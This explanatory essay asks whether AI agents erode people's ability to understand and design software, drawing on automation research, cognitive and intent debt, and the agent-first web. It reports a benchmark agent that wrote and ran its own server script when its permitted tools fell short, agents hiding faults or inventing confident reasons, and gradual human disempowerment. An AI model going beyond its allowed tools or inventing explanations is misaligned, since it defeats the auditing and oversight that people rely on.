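# Do AI agents erode people's ability to design and understand the software they use?

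## What agents do inside software, and what it means to understand a system

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that uses software tools to carry out many steps towards a goal, without a person directing each one. Agents now operate software made for people, and they write and change its code. Some researchers think that users, engineers and organisations are losing the ability to understand and design the systems they depend on. Others think that people are moving on to different work, or that agents let many more people shape software.

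Filing an expense claim is a small example of the work that agents are changing. An employee back from a trip opens the expense system in a browser, starts a report, types in the hotel bill, picks a cost category from a menu and attaches a photograph of the receipt. When a warning appears that her dinner exceeds the daily limit, she adds a justification and submits the report. By her third trip, she knows the limit and which categories the finance department tends to query. The screens, forms, menus and commands she uses are the system's *human interface*.

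In March 2026 SAP Concur, which sells travel and expense software, announced an agent for this job. It creates the report, adds the transactions and fills in the custom fields (Salivio, 2026, *SAP Concur adds AI agents, deeper card & travel links*). SAP lists two companion agents, one that infers missing receipt details and one that audits the report before submission. The employee mostly has to look over the result and fix what the audit flags.

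### Three ways into a system

An agent can file the claim through the same interface the employee uses, by reading the page, clicking and typing. *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents* (2026) deals with agents of this kind.

An agent can also call an *agent interface*, a software layer that developers build for agents, with structured inputs and outputs and no screen. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) adds that this layer should have explicit semantics and deterministic execution. To submit the expense claim, the agent would send the amount, currency, date and category as labelled fields and get back a claim number or a specific error.

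An agent can also write or change the system's code. Suppose the finance department wants every meal above €60 to go to a second approver. An engineer describes the rule to a coding agent, which inspects the existing code, edits the files and runs the tests. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) calls delegating multi-step work like this "agentic coding". Unlike filing a claim, adding the rule changes the system for everyone in the firm.

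The route an agent takes into software affects both its cost and its success rate. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) gave agents 729 business tasks on three platforms. With the model Claude Opus 4.6, agents that worked through the browser completed 79.9% of the tasks at an average of $3.97 per task. Agents with a ready-made catalogue of narrow tools completed only 39.2%, at $0.58. Agents that wrote short scripts against the platform's API, the interface through which other programs talk to it, completed 78.7% at $1.22, and agents with a single general tool for calling the API completed 79.2% at $0.25. This section treats those scripts as a way of using software, not as coding, because they don't change the system. The tasks were simple, and the researchers work for ServiceNow, which sells one of the three platforms. Still,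 if agents succeed about as often through the screen as through the API but cost three to sixteen times as much, vendors have an obvious reason to build for the API.

Some functions are, in practice, available only on the screen. The browser agent could act as another user on ServiceNow in two clicks, while the script-writing agent never managed it. The routes can also overlap. The agent with the fixed catalogue of tools was supposed to be the narrow, controlled option, but on 12 ServiceNow tasks it found no tool for the data it needed, so it created a script on the server and ran it. Bechard and colleagues point out that this workaround is harder to audit than the request it replaced.

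Few people in this field want to get rid of the graphical interface. *CLI-Anything* (2026), which argues for command layers built for agents, keeps the graphical interface for people and as a fallback. Wang and colleagues go further and expect it often to become secondary, used for supervision, debugging and exceptions.

### Understanding and design ability

*Understanding* a system means being able to say what it does and why, predict what a change would do, and repair or extend it. We can test these abilities by asking the employee why her claim went to a second approver, or asking the engineer what would happen to claims in Swiss francs if the limit dropped to €50. We can also plant a fault and see whether the engineer finds it, or request a new rule and see whether his change fits the code around it.

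Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, had 35 participants write one piece of code themselves and produce another with a language model. The experimenters then inserted small errors, such as a number off by one or a reversed condition, and recorded how many each participant found and how long the search took. This tests the first half of repair, finding the fault. A person could do well at it and still be unable to explain why the program treats invoices the way it does.

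Oertel and colleagues also judge comprehension relative to a task. Whether somebody "understands the expense system" depends on what they need to do with it. The employee can file claims for thirty years without knowing how the approval code works, but the engineer who has to change that code needs to know.

*Design ability* is being able to decide how a system should work and to get it built or changed that way. One could test it by giving someone a need that no existing feature meets, then checking whether she can decide what the system should do, including in awkward cases, and whether the result does that. A person can have design ability without understanding the system, or understand it without being able to design it. An employee who has been frustrated by the cost-centre menu for years may know exactly what is wrong with it but have no means of changing it. A finance manager who gets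 an agent to add the €60 rule has changed the system without knowing how the rule works. It is also debatable how much of the change she designed if the agent decided what happens to claims already in the queue.

### Naur's argument that a program is a theory

Much of the current worry rests on an argument by the computer scientist Peter Naur. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that programmers mainly produce a theory in their own heads, and that the program text and its documentation are secondary. He took "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A person has a theory in this sense if she can do something well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

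According to Naur, a programmer who has the theory of a program can relate each part of the program to the part of the world it handles, explain why each part is as it is, and respond sensibly when somebody wants the program to do something new.

Naur argued that she could not write all this down because the last ability, changing a program well, depends on seeing how a new demand resembles what the program already does. He thought that nobody can state the criteria for such a resemblance, any more than for the likeness between two faces or two wines. A document cannot hold the judgement about which of its statements and rules apply to a case that its writer never imagined.

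In one of his two cases, a group had written a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a machine, and a second group set out to extend it. The second group had the full annotated code, written design discussions and access to the first group. Even so, they several times proposed patches that would have wrecked the compiler's structure, although the documentation discussed at length the facilities they should have used. The first group saw the problem at once and offered simple solutions. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the first group's help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but later additions had made it useless.

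The other case was a monitoring system for factories, with about 200,000 lines of code per installation. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it since its design, and could not think of any further documentation that would help them. The groups who ran the installations had full documentation and guidance, but regularly got stuck on problems that these programmers solved easily.

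Naur concluded that a program "dies" when the team that holds its theory dissolves. The program may keep running and producing useful results, and its death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change. He called reviving a program from documentation alone "strictly impossible" and recommended that a new team discard the old code and start again.

Two cases cannot support that last step. They show only that good documentation was not enough for capable people on those projects. Naur also had no reason to consider language models, which do not get their grasp of resemblance from written rules. His argument is aimed at rules, so it leaves open whether an agent could hold something like the theory of a program. Even if one could, the people responsible for the program would still lack that theory, and the agent would have to retain its version. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, a review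 of 76 sources by Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026), includes one practitioner's complaint that what an agent works out in a session vanishes when the session ends, whereas a departing senior engineer leaves traces in notes and chat histories.

### Three claims, and who bears the loss

Writers on agents often conflate three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that individuals lose understanding or skill, as when an engineer can no longer trace a fault unaided. The second is that organisations lose knowledge of their own systems, as when nobody at a firm can say why an approval rule exempts contractors. The third is that the software environment develops in a way that nobody chose. For example, every vendor might add an agent interface and stop improving its forms, until filing a claim by hand is barely possible.

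Any of these could be true without the others. If the three people who built the expense system resign in the same month, the firm loses its knowledge of the system, even though every engineer remains as skilled as before. Naur called this program death, and it can happen without AI. Conversely, Tavantzis and colleagues note that a gap in one engineer's understanding need not be a problem while a colleague can fill it. The forms could deteriorate even if all the users and engineers were experts.

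*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) refers to older case studies of software teams in which no single developer understood the whole system. So if nobody at a firm understands all of its software, that is not evidence of decline. Researchers would have to show that the team as a whole knows less than its work requires, or less than it used to.

These losses also affect people and firms differently. An employee who forgets how to fill in the expense form may be glad to, and she probably never knew much about the system behind it. An engineer who forgets how that system works loses knowledge that his livelihood depends on. The loss may not matter to his firm until it has to change the system, answer an auditor or manage without the agent. A firm can also benefit while its engineers lose, if it ships faster with staff who are easier to replace.

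### Terms for what goes wrong

*Deskilling* has two senses. A worker can lose a skill through disuse, like an accounts clerk who no longer spots miscoded claims after an agent has filed them for five years. Or an employer can redesign a job so that it needs less skill, for example by replacing the clerk with someone who only presses "approve", even though the clerk may not have lost any skill.

*Automation complacency* means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants, because it usually works. An approver who has stopped opening the receipts is complacent. *Automation bias* means accepting a system's suggestion despite contrary evidence or against one's own judgement. An approver shows this bias if they open a receipt, see €40 where the agent has entered €400, and let the agent's figure stand. Telling people to check more might reduce complacency, but it is less likely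 to reduce automation bias, because the approver in the second example had already checked the receipt.

*Cognitive debt*, also called comprehension debt, is the gap between how a system works and what the people responsible for it understand. It grows when the system changes faster than they can follow. It differs from the older idea of technical debt, which is the extra work that shortcuts in the code create later. Clean, well-tested code can still carry cognitive debt if nobody knows why it was written that way.

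A blog post by Storey, a software engineering researcher at the University of Victoria, brought the term into wide use in February 2026. She described a student team that by week seven or eight could not make simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code, but when she questioned them, no one could explain the design decisions or how the parts were meant to fit together. This is one teacher's account of one team, with no comparison group working without AI, and student projects also failed before 2023. Her later example, in *Cognitive Tours* (2026), is narrower and easier to check because it comes from her own work. She reports making more than 20 changes to a tool in one evening of AI-assisted work and recording none of them in the project map she kept for that purpose. The next day, an automated comparison found a decision that contradicted the project's written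 design record. A new collaborator relying on the map would have learned the opposite of what the code did.

Researchers have not settled on a definition of cognitive debt. Storey treats it as a property of a team. Oertel and colleagues define an individual version, in which a person understands too little for a specific task, and note that other researchers use the term for a decline in a person's mental engagement. Tavantzis and colleagues measure the debt as the gap between what people understand and what present or future work requires them to understand. By that measure, a prototype that a team will throw away next month may carry almost no debt, even if no one understands it.

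Teams can also put off learning how their software works. A developer in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes handing each bug to the agent to analyse and fix, then running regression tests, which check that existing functions still work. This keeps the system in service without improving the developer's understanding of it.

### Where the positions part

Pessimists argue that agents take over the work through which people came to understand systems, so skill and organisational knowledge decline. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend this argument to supervision, claiming that prolonged use of AI systems weakens the abilities needed to oversee them. Others reply that agents are a new *abstraction*, a layer that lets people use a system without knowing the details beneath it. Another reply is that agents make *malleable software*,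 which users can reshape to fit their needs, accessible to people who cannot program. *Skills for the future software profession* (2026) predicts a division of labour in which agents provide the engineering knowledge and people provide knowledge of the organisation and its goals.

The disagreement is about five questions. Do people who delegate to an agent understand less of the result, and do they still understand enough for what they have to do? Does unused skill fade over months and years, or does it come back with a little practice? Who decides how software works when an agent fills in what the request left out? Can people still provide *human oversight* of a system they understand less well than they used to? Human oversight means that people monitor an automated system with the knowledge and power to correct or stop it. Finally, should a firm keep paying engineers who could manage without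 the agent when it may not need them for years?

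## The case that automation removes the practice understanding depends on

The engineer who maintains the expense system learned it by working on it, not by studying it. He learned how it converts currencies when a Swiss claim came out wrong, and about the contractor exemption by breaking it. This work gave him a *mental model*, a picture of the system's parts and how they affect one another, which lets him predict what a change will do.

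Suppose an agent takes over a programmer's routine work of small fixes, new fields and changed limits. He stops adding to his mental model of the system, and some of what he remembers stops being true as the agent changes the code. A colleague who joins the next year never builds a model at all. On most days this causes no trouble because the agent can handle the work. When a problem comes up that the agent can't handle, it will probably be a hard one, since the agent has already dealt with the easy ones, and the firm will give it to people who haven't done much work on the system for a year.

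None of the steps in this argument depends on language models. People who study control rooms and cockpits worked it out decades ago and have tested parts of it.

### What automation leaves the operator

The classic version of this argument is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). It deals mainly with process plants, where operators in a control room keep temperatures, pressures and flows at their targets. Designers may automate such a plant to remove operators they consider unreliable, but the designers' own mistakes can be a major source of operating problems. Designers can also automate only what they know how to automate, so the operator is left with an arbitrary set of tasks that nobody planned as a job. The operator also has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

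Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill. When experienced operators move a process to a new level, they make few adjustments and the output settles smoothly, whereas under a novice it swings around the target. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has only been watching may now be a novice again, because the judgement of how much to adjust, and when, fades without use. He also has trouble interpreting his instruments, since a swing could come from a fault in the plant or from his own clumsy correction. He needs more skill than usual, because something has probably gone wrong when he has to take over.

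Bainbridge treated knowledge separately from manual skill. To deal with an unfamiliar fault, operators have to invent a strategy, which requires knowing how the process behaves. They recall this knowledge more easily the more often they use it, and they acquire it only by acting on the process and seeing what happens. Trainees who are taught it in a classroom without practical exercises will understand little of it and remember less. Automation therefore leads experienced operators to forget what they knew and keeps new ones from learning it properly. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

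Operators need to know what the process has been doing in the last few minutes. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who has to take over at once doesn't have that feel, however well he knows the plant.

Bainbridge cited studies showing that even a highly motivated person can't effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Alarms can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper problem is that the operator can't check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because the firm installed it to decide faster and better than he does. He can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, and it's unclear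 how he should do that if his own judgement wasn't good enough for the job.

More reliable automation gives people less practice at stepping in. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems may therefore need the greatest investment in training.

Bainbridge's paper is five pages long and reports no experiment. She backed her points about manual skill and vigilance with other people's studies, but offered no data on the next generation of operators. She also gave an anecdote about an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She connected this with the importance of skill to the people who have it, because an operator who has kept his skill knows that he can take over.

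### What the laboratory experiments found

Ten years later, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested the monitoring part of the argument with a flight simulation on a personal computer. Forty people took part in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for malfunctions, and the experimenters recorded whether they noticed the ones it missed. For some participants the routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low, while for others its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people with the variable one.

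Some routines in the constant condition were consistently poor, so it seems that people can stop checking a system because it is steady, even if it isn't very good. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whatever the automation's reliability, so they were evidently able to spot the failures they missed when they had other things to do. The result fits Bainbridge's remark about vigilance only loosely, although the half-hour sessions ended at about the point where she expected attention to fail. For software, it suggests that an engineer who reads one agent's change with nothing else to do is in a much better position to spot failures than one who supervises three agents while answering messages.

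Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied how people take over when automation fails. Participants did a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that gives advice based on specialists' knowledge, and then the system failed. Low *situation awareness*, a person's grasp of what is going on in a system and where it is heading, went with slower decisions after the failure. Endsley and Kiris thought awareness was low most likely because people had moved from actively working on the problem to passively taking in the system's output. The loss of awareness also depended a good deal on how much control people kept. Slower decisions can be fatal in a cockpit but may be tolerable in an accounts department.

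These experiments support the claims about attention and awareness, but two hours at a simulator is too short for anyone to lose a skill. Showing that skill fades requires evidence from people such as pilots and doctors over months and years.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed the research that followed. They concluded that complacency arises when several tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not remove it. Automation bias also affected both groups, and teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. This is a problem for any firm that plans to rely on senior engineers to catch agents' mistakes. Experts may well notice more than novices when they check an agent's work, but expertise doesn't seem to make them check it.

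Giving people some of the work back is more promising. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or giving them time on a simulator if that wasn't possible. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, a computer simulation of these effects, treats it as well established that intermittently returning control to the operator can prevent complacency. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explores settings between manual and fully automatic control, which also keep the operator involved. The equivalent for the engineer would be to fix every fifth bug himself, though nobody in this literature tested that on programmers.

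### Cognitive debt and intent debt

In software, the same worry is called cognitive debt. Storey explains its growth much as Bainbridge explained the operator's lack of knowledge. Developers who write code from scratch, even messy code, have to struggle with it and so form at least a partial mental model of it. If an agent writes the same code, they can accept it without that struggle. They may also learn less about the problem the code is supposed to solve, because developers repeatedly discover while building a solution that they had misunderstood what was wanted.

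Not all delegation has this effect. Storey uses Shaw and Nave's distinction between cognitive offloading, where someone gives a well-defined task to a tool such as a spell-checker, and cognitive surrender, where someone adopts an AI system's answers with minimal scrutiny. Shaw and Nave found that surrender raised people's confidence even when the AI was wrong. Storey thinks this helps explain why teams don't notice the debt until they are stuck.

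Storey's main example is the student team that got stuck about halfway through an entrepreneurship course. In her original post, she attributed this to cognitive debt. When she retold the story in March, she added a second diagnosis, that the students had also failed to write down or communicate the reasons for their decisions. She calls this *intent debt*, the absence or erosion of a record of the goals, constraints and reasons that should guide how a system develops.

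Storey doesn't say how much of the students' code AI tools wrote, which further weakens the example. She also thinks the students were right to focus on getting quick feedback on their ideas, so some of the debt may have been worth taking on.

However, experienced programmers recognised the description. Willison (2026), who blogs about programming with AI, called Storey's post the best explanation of the term he had seen. In a later talk, Storey quoted him admitting that he had been getting lost in his own projects after prompting for features without reviewing how the AI implemented them.

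A practitioner asked Storey, roughly, whether it matters that nobody has written down why a system is as it is if everyone on the team already knows. In *The Missing Stop Sign*, Storey (2026) answers with the country crossroads of her childhood in Ireland. Many had no stop sign, but the locals knew who had right of way, and things were generally fine until a driver from out of town arrived. A team like that has intent debt, because its reasons are unrecorded, but little cognitive debt, because its members understand them. Storey also describes projects that have recorded their intentions well but whose developers are still lost, so she thinks helping people find their way through the records may matter more than producing them.

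Osmani (2026), in *The Intent Debt*, calls intent debt the one kind of debt that coding agents can't reduce for a team. Agents can tidy messy code and explain what it does, but they can't recover the reasons behind it if nobody recorded them.

Storey also expects the debts to make one another worse. A newcomer who can't find out what a system is for builds a poor model of it, makes poor changes, and leaves code that is harder for the next person to understand. *The Nature of Technical Debt in Research Software* (2026) hypothesizes a similar spiral for scientific software, in which AI tools flatten the learning curve at the expense of technical skill.

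Several readers objected that all this is just bad engineering. One of them, Michael Würsch, argued that clear specifications, rigorous reviews, extensive tests and documented architecture should prevent the loss. Storey, in *Cognitive debt*, agrees in principle, but replies that AI has made it so easy to add to a system that its structure can change faster than a team can understand it, and that even disciplined teams must now deliberately hold back. This is a large concession, because if a team can keep its understanding by slowing down, then using agents doesn't inevitably destroy it, and much depends on whether managers will pay for the slower pace.

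### From the control room to the codebase

In one respect, the argument is stronger for software than for the plants Bainbridge described, because a plant mostly stays the same while software keeps changing. An operator who has spent five years only watching may be rusty, but what he remembers about the boiler is still true. The engineer's knowledge of the expense system can be out of date within days, even if he has forgotten nothing.

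The comparison between industrial plants and software is weaker when it comes to time pressure. Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they have time, but have difficulty acting quickly. Most faults in an expense system can wait until someone has read the code. She recommended automatic shutdown for plants where shutting down was simple and cheap, and software teams can often respond similarly by restoring last week's version. Restoring it won't help much if the finance department discovers in November that the system has been paying the wrong people since June.

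Automation may also make some faults harder to see. Bainbridge warned that an automatic controller can hide a failure by compensating for it until the failure is beyond control, and she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. An AI agent can hide faults in the same way. When the ServiceNow agent found no suitable tool, it created its own script on the server, and someone who looked only at the result could easily have missed the problem with the tools.

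The biggest difference is that an engineer can ask the agent questions, whereas nobody in 1983 could ask a pressure controller why it had closed a valve. The engineer can ask what the approval code does, have the agent trace a Swiss claim through the system, and get it to quiz him afterwards. Some of the practitioners whose accounts Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed recommend this. If it works, he doesn't need to keep a complete mental model of the system, as long as he can rebuild enough of it in the time he has when something goes wrong.

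He can learn only so much this way because, as Storey points out, the reasons behind a design and the ideas somebody considered and discarded are often missing from the code. An agent asked about them can only infer an answer. One practitioner in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues complains that AI may invent a confident-sounding reason, which he considers worse than admitting it doesn't know.

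Memory research suggested that people remember information better the more they have to process its meaning, so Bainbridge wondered how much an operator would learn about a plant from a computer display he could take in without thinking. A fluent explanation from an agent may likewise help an engineer fix a fault but leave him needing to ask again next month. Bainbridge also observed that an operator who follows a computer's advice gets no practice in being intelligent. If she was right, an engineer could manage day to day by questioning the agent instead of understanding the software, yet be no better prepared for when the agent gives a wrong answer.

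Storey has designed a tool around this concern. Its AI component picks out recent decisions worth recording and asks the developer about them, but by default the developer writes the explanation. If the developer wants a draft, the tool first prompts them to try writing one. Storey expects that effort to build understanding but hasn't yet tested whether it does. Storey (2026) also acknowledges that nobody knows how well existing theories of how programmers understand code will apply when agents write the code, the specifications and the stated reasons. Trials with coding assistants have begun to measure how much people take in.

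A post in the blog series *AI and the ironies of automation*, which applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, predicts that experts who mostly oversee agents will lose their skills and become "beginners who once were experts". The post concedes that this deterioration was not yet visible at the time of writing, because people had been using agents for only a few months and still did much of the work themselves.

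### If the agent never failed

Much of the case assumes that the agent sometimes fails. If it carried out every request as stated and never introduced a fault, nobody would have to take over from it, so it would matter little if engineers lost the skill to do so. An approver who never opened a receipt wouldn't be complacent, since there would be no errors to miss. The engineer could forget how the currency code works, much as most programmers manage without knowing what their compiler produces.

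Bainbridge's final irony applies to an agent that is very good but not perfect. As failures become rarer, people get less practice, and each failure takes longer to fix. That isn't enough to prove that a firm is worse off, because its total repair time also depends on how many failures it has. One practitioner whom Tavantzis and colleagues quote says that a ten-minute fix becomes a four-hour investigation when no one understands the system, which is 24 times as long. Even then, the firm would spend less time on repairs if the agent had cut the number of failures by a factor of 30, though more if it had cut them by a factor of ten. These figures are one person's illustration, and hours are a poor measure of some failures, since a single fault that nobody can repair could outweigh years of saved time.

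A perfect agent would still need someone to tell it what to do. The finance manager who wants a second approver for meals above €60 hasn't said whether a €65 dinner for two needs one, so the agent has to guess or ask. To answer well, she needs to know something about how the system treats claims now and why. If nobody at the firm knows, she may agree to a sensible-looking option that undoes a rule the auditors once insisted on, and the code would do exactly what she agreed to. Intent debt, and the part of cognitive debt that concerns what a system is for, can therefore cause harm even when the agent makes no mistake.

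To set an approval limit, a user may well need to know only her own business if a perfect agent asks her the right questions and spells out the consequences. But in a system with thousands of interacting rules, no one could read all the consequences of a change, so someone has to decide which ones are worth her attention. If the agent decides, it is doing a good part of the design work.

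## The case that software is being reshaped without human architects

The way vendors and their customers respond to agents could leave a firm with software that nobody chose and few people can follow, even if no engineer forgets anything, every approver opens every receipt, and the agents work well.

In an invented example, a firm requires a second manager to approve any purchase above €5,000. At first the rule is a line of code in the firm's purchasing system. An employee who enters €6,200 for a pump sees a new field for a second approver, with a sentence explaining why. After a few orders she could state the rule, and so could the finance manager who asked for it and the engineer who wrote the line. To change the rule, the finance manager picks a new figure and the engineer edits the code.

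### Why vendors build for agents

Lù, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web*, argue that interfaces designed for people work badly for agents. A screenshot leaves out whatever is inside a closed menu. The page's underlying structure includes it, but can run to more than a million tokens, the pieces of text that AI vendors charge for processing. They estimated that an agent reading pages that long through a 20-step task would cost roughly $40. That is an extreme case, since the browser agents that Bechard and colleagues tested cost about a tenth as much per task. APIs avoid the problem but usually offer fewer actions than the screen. Agents also depend on details that developers feel free to change, so a code rewrite that leaves a site looking the same to a person can make it look completely different to an agent.

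Lù and colleagues therefore want researchers to help design an "Agentic Web Interface", a standard way for agents to move around a site. They offer principles for it but no prototype. One principle is that a person should be able to pause and redirect the agent. They also suggest mirroring the agent's actions on the ordinary screen. Site owners would benefit too, because they could queue agents to keep pages fast for human visitors.

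Wang and colleagues propose rebuilding the software itself around "invocable capabilities", small self-contained functions that an agent can run without human help. In the purchasing system, these might be "check budget", "request approval" and "place order". People would still design each function, but the agent would choose and combine them as it works instead of following the sequence a designer set for the form. Wang and colleagues argue this conceptually and report no measurements.

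Some vendors have started adapting their software for agents. According to Axios' *Software needs to evolve to make way for the agents* (May 2026), Salesforce had just announced a platform that opens its main software directly to agents. The head of Box, which sells file storage, said all software would have to be available without a screen. The head of Zapier, which connects business programs, expected agents to become the main users of software, though he didn't think people would stop using it. All three firms sell products to this market.

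Other firms have tried to keep AI systems out. Bandara, Gore and colleagues report in *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) that in July 2025 Cloudflare, whose network carries more than 16% of the world's internet traffic, began blocking AI crawlers by default and admitting them only with permission. Crawlers mostly collect pages and don't place orders, but the decision shows that companies can refuse AI access when it costs them more than it brings in.

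Now suppose the purchasing system gets an agent interface. The employee asks her agent for a pump, the agent sends the amount, and the system returns a message that the order needs a second approval. The rule is still one line of code, and the same two people can change it. It may even be easier to look up. Wang and colleagues want an agent interface to state its constraints, side effects and ways of failing, much of which designers can leave out of an interface for people. But the employee no longer sees the rule in her work, and a colleague hired next year may never hear of it.

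### What happens to the forms

If most orders arrive through the agent interface, the vendor has less reason to maintain the form. Say the finance manager lowers the limit to €4,000. The engineer updates the code and the documentation for agents, but nobody corrects the explanatory sentence on the form. The few employees who still order by hand would now state the wrong rule, and they are too few for their complaints to have much effect.

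Agents can make human interfaces worse even when nobody neglects them. Lù and colleagues point out that heavy agent traffic can slow a site down for its human visitors. Site owners also use CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to tell people from machines, to keep agents out. These have become harder as agents have improved, and they now shut out some people too.

Some proposals treat web pages for people as temporary. Bandara and colleagues would keep them alongside content for agents during a transition, then move in phases to publishing for agents first. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Web*, keep people as the "end users" but make agents the "mid users", which navigate the web for them. They expect some services to exist mainly for agents, and agents to write some of the content that other agents read. The owner of a page that no people read won't find out if it becomes unreadable to them.

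Microsoft, which sells both business software and agents, disagrees that interfaces will disappear. It expects them to become the place where people review work and hand it over, in software that serves both people and agents. *The Interface Is No Longer the Product*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, predicts that agents will edit a structured record of the work, with slides and dashboards generated from it as needed. It also calls for tools that show what an agent changed and ask for approval, because people need to understand a change before they trust it.

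The form for entering an order could get worse while the screen for checking orders improves. That would suit the person who approves orders, but it wouldn't help an employee who wants to place an order herself because her agent keeps choosing the wrong supplier. All of this is forecasting, and only measurements of real websites and code can show how much of it is happening.

### When the rule becomes an instruction

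*The Bitter Lesson for Software*, a blog post, argues that agents will replace much fixed code. In machine learning, the "bitter lesson" is that general methods with enough computing power repeatedly outperform programs built on expert knowledge, such as rules of thumb for chess. The post sees business software as similarly handmade. Its first example is purchasing software, which forces every order through a set sequence of approval, invoice matching and payment. It suggests that programmers often imposed such structure only because code required it, and that agents can handle messy cases directly. Agents would take over higher-level tasks, with clearly defined points for human input, while basic operations such as saving a document to a server would stay in code.

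Microsoft has a commercial version of this idea. It wants the logic of how a company operates, such as how a report gets approved, to move out of workflows built for people and into "skills" that agents call on. Microsoft doesn't say how much of a skill would be fixed code and how much would be written instructions.

In the example, the engineer deletes the line and the finance manager writes an instruction telling the agent to send large or unusual purchases to a second manager, but not to hold up urgent repairs. This may well be a better rule. The old one would have delayed a €5,100 pump while the warehouse flooded, and let through five €4,900 orders to the same supplier. The finance manager can also rewrite the new rule herself in a minute, without waiting for the engineer, so in one respect she is better able to design the software she uses.

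She has also lost some understanding. She can recite the instruction, but she can't say whether a €3,800 order from a new supplier will go to a second manager. The engineer can't either, because no line of code decides it anymore, so they would have to test it to find out.

At a further stage, nobody writes an instruction, and the agent works out from past approvals which orders to refer, so there is no written rule to recite. The finance manager could add an instruction, but she couldn't easily tell how it would combine with what the agent already does. If the vendor then replaces the underlying model, the firm's purchasing rule might change even though nobody at the firm changed anything.

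The chess comparison is weaker than it looks, because chess programs can be judged by whether they win. An approval rule has to produce sensible decisions, but it also has to let employees know where they stand, give auditors something to check, and apply to everyone, including the director's friends. Rigidity helps a rule do these things, because a supplier can't negotiate an exception to a coded rule but might persuade an agent to make one. Someone could fully accept the post's forecast and still regret the outcome, because people would probably understand the processes around them less well.

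Firms can combine fixed code with an agent's judgement. An article from the technical publisher O'Reilly calls for deterministic guardrails around agents in place of more prompting. For example, code in the purchasing system could send every order above €5,000 to a second manager, while the agent decides which smaller orders look odd.

The two parts of the structural argument therefore describe opposite effects. Agent interfaces push firms to state their rules more exactly, while replacing code with agents' judgement makes the rules harder to state. A firm that adopted agent interfaces but kept its code could end up with better-documented rules than it had when everybody used the form.

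### Winner on not knowing what we have made

Winner (1977) argued in *Autonomous Technology* that people in an advanced society can't design, repair or often even operate most of what they depend on. Each person knows one or a few things well, and nobody can follow how all the parts connect. Winner therefore thought that Thomas Hobbes's view no longer applied to anyone in such a society. Hobbes had held that we can be most certain about artificial things, because we put them together and can take them apart. Winner also thought the novelist Arthur Koestler was unfair to blame people for refusing to learn how their surroundings work, since no one could learn more than a small fraction of it.

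He called this condition manifest complexity. Electronics added a concealed kind, in which machines handle business that people used to conduct face to face or on paper. Passing a purchase order across four desks is tedious, but the four people who handle it each know something about how the firm buys things. Once a computer handles the order, employees see only that it went through.

If Winner was right, most people had stopped understanding the technology around them decades before agents existed, so agents can't be blamed for that. In his account, people have to take a great deal on faith, trusting that specialists understand the separate parts. With agents, that may no longer be true. An employee who can't explain the approval rule can ask the engineer who can, but if the rule consists of an agent's judgement, there may be nobody who can explain it.

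Winner also discussed the French thinker Jacques Ellul, who wrote as if the whole technical system, built piece by piece by millions of people, had a will of its own. Winner was reluctant to take this literally. He thought people talked of autonomous technology when they could not make sense of the complicated things they lived with. On this reading, we can explain why a firm has lost track of how it buys pumps without supposing that purchasing agents want anything.

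A firm's aims may also change to suit its tools. Winner called this "reverse adaptation", which the audio magazine Mars Hill Audio summarises as adjusting human ends to match the available technology. Suppose a firm's purchasing policy lets site managers approve a purchase because they know the supplier. Agents can't apply that exception reliably, so the firm drops it, and within a few years everyone describes the simpler policy as what the firm wanted all along.

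### Why software suited people in the first place

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve human interests as well as they do partly because people act deliberately to influence them, such as by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They think another reason is easier to overlook because it has always been present. These systems have needed human labour and thought to function, so they have had to keep people reasonably able and willing to take part. If AI does the work more cheaply, that need goes away. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits, for example, has less reason to represent its citizens.

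Competition can cause this without any AI system seizing power. A firm that insists on strict human oversight will probably lose ground to one that doesn't. Firms and workers may also stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to take it over, even before AI can do the job, which makes the handover more likely. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the process could leave humanity permanently unable to command resources or influence events.

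The same reasoning applies on a much smaller scale to software. Microsoft points out that vendors long had to make every feature discoverable and every workflow learnable, because a person had to operate it. Software could do only as much as a person could navigate. Microsoft welcomes the end of that limit, but the limit also protected people. A firm couldn't buy anything if its employees couldn't make sense of the purchasing system, so the vendor had to keep it intelligible. When agents do the buying, the vendor can let the system become too confusing for people to use without losing customers.

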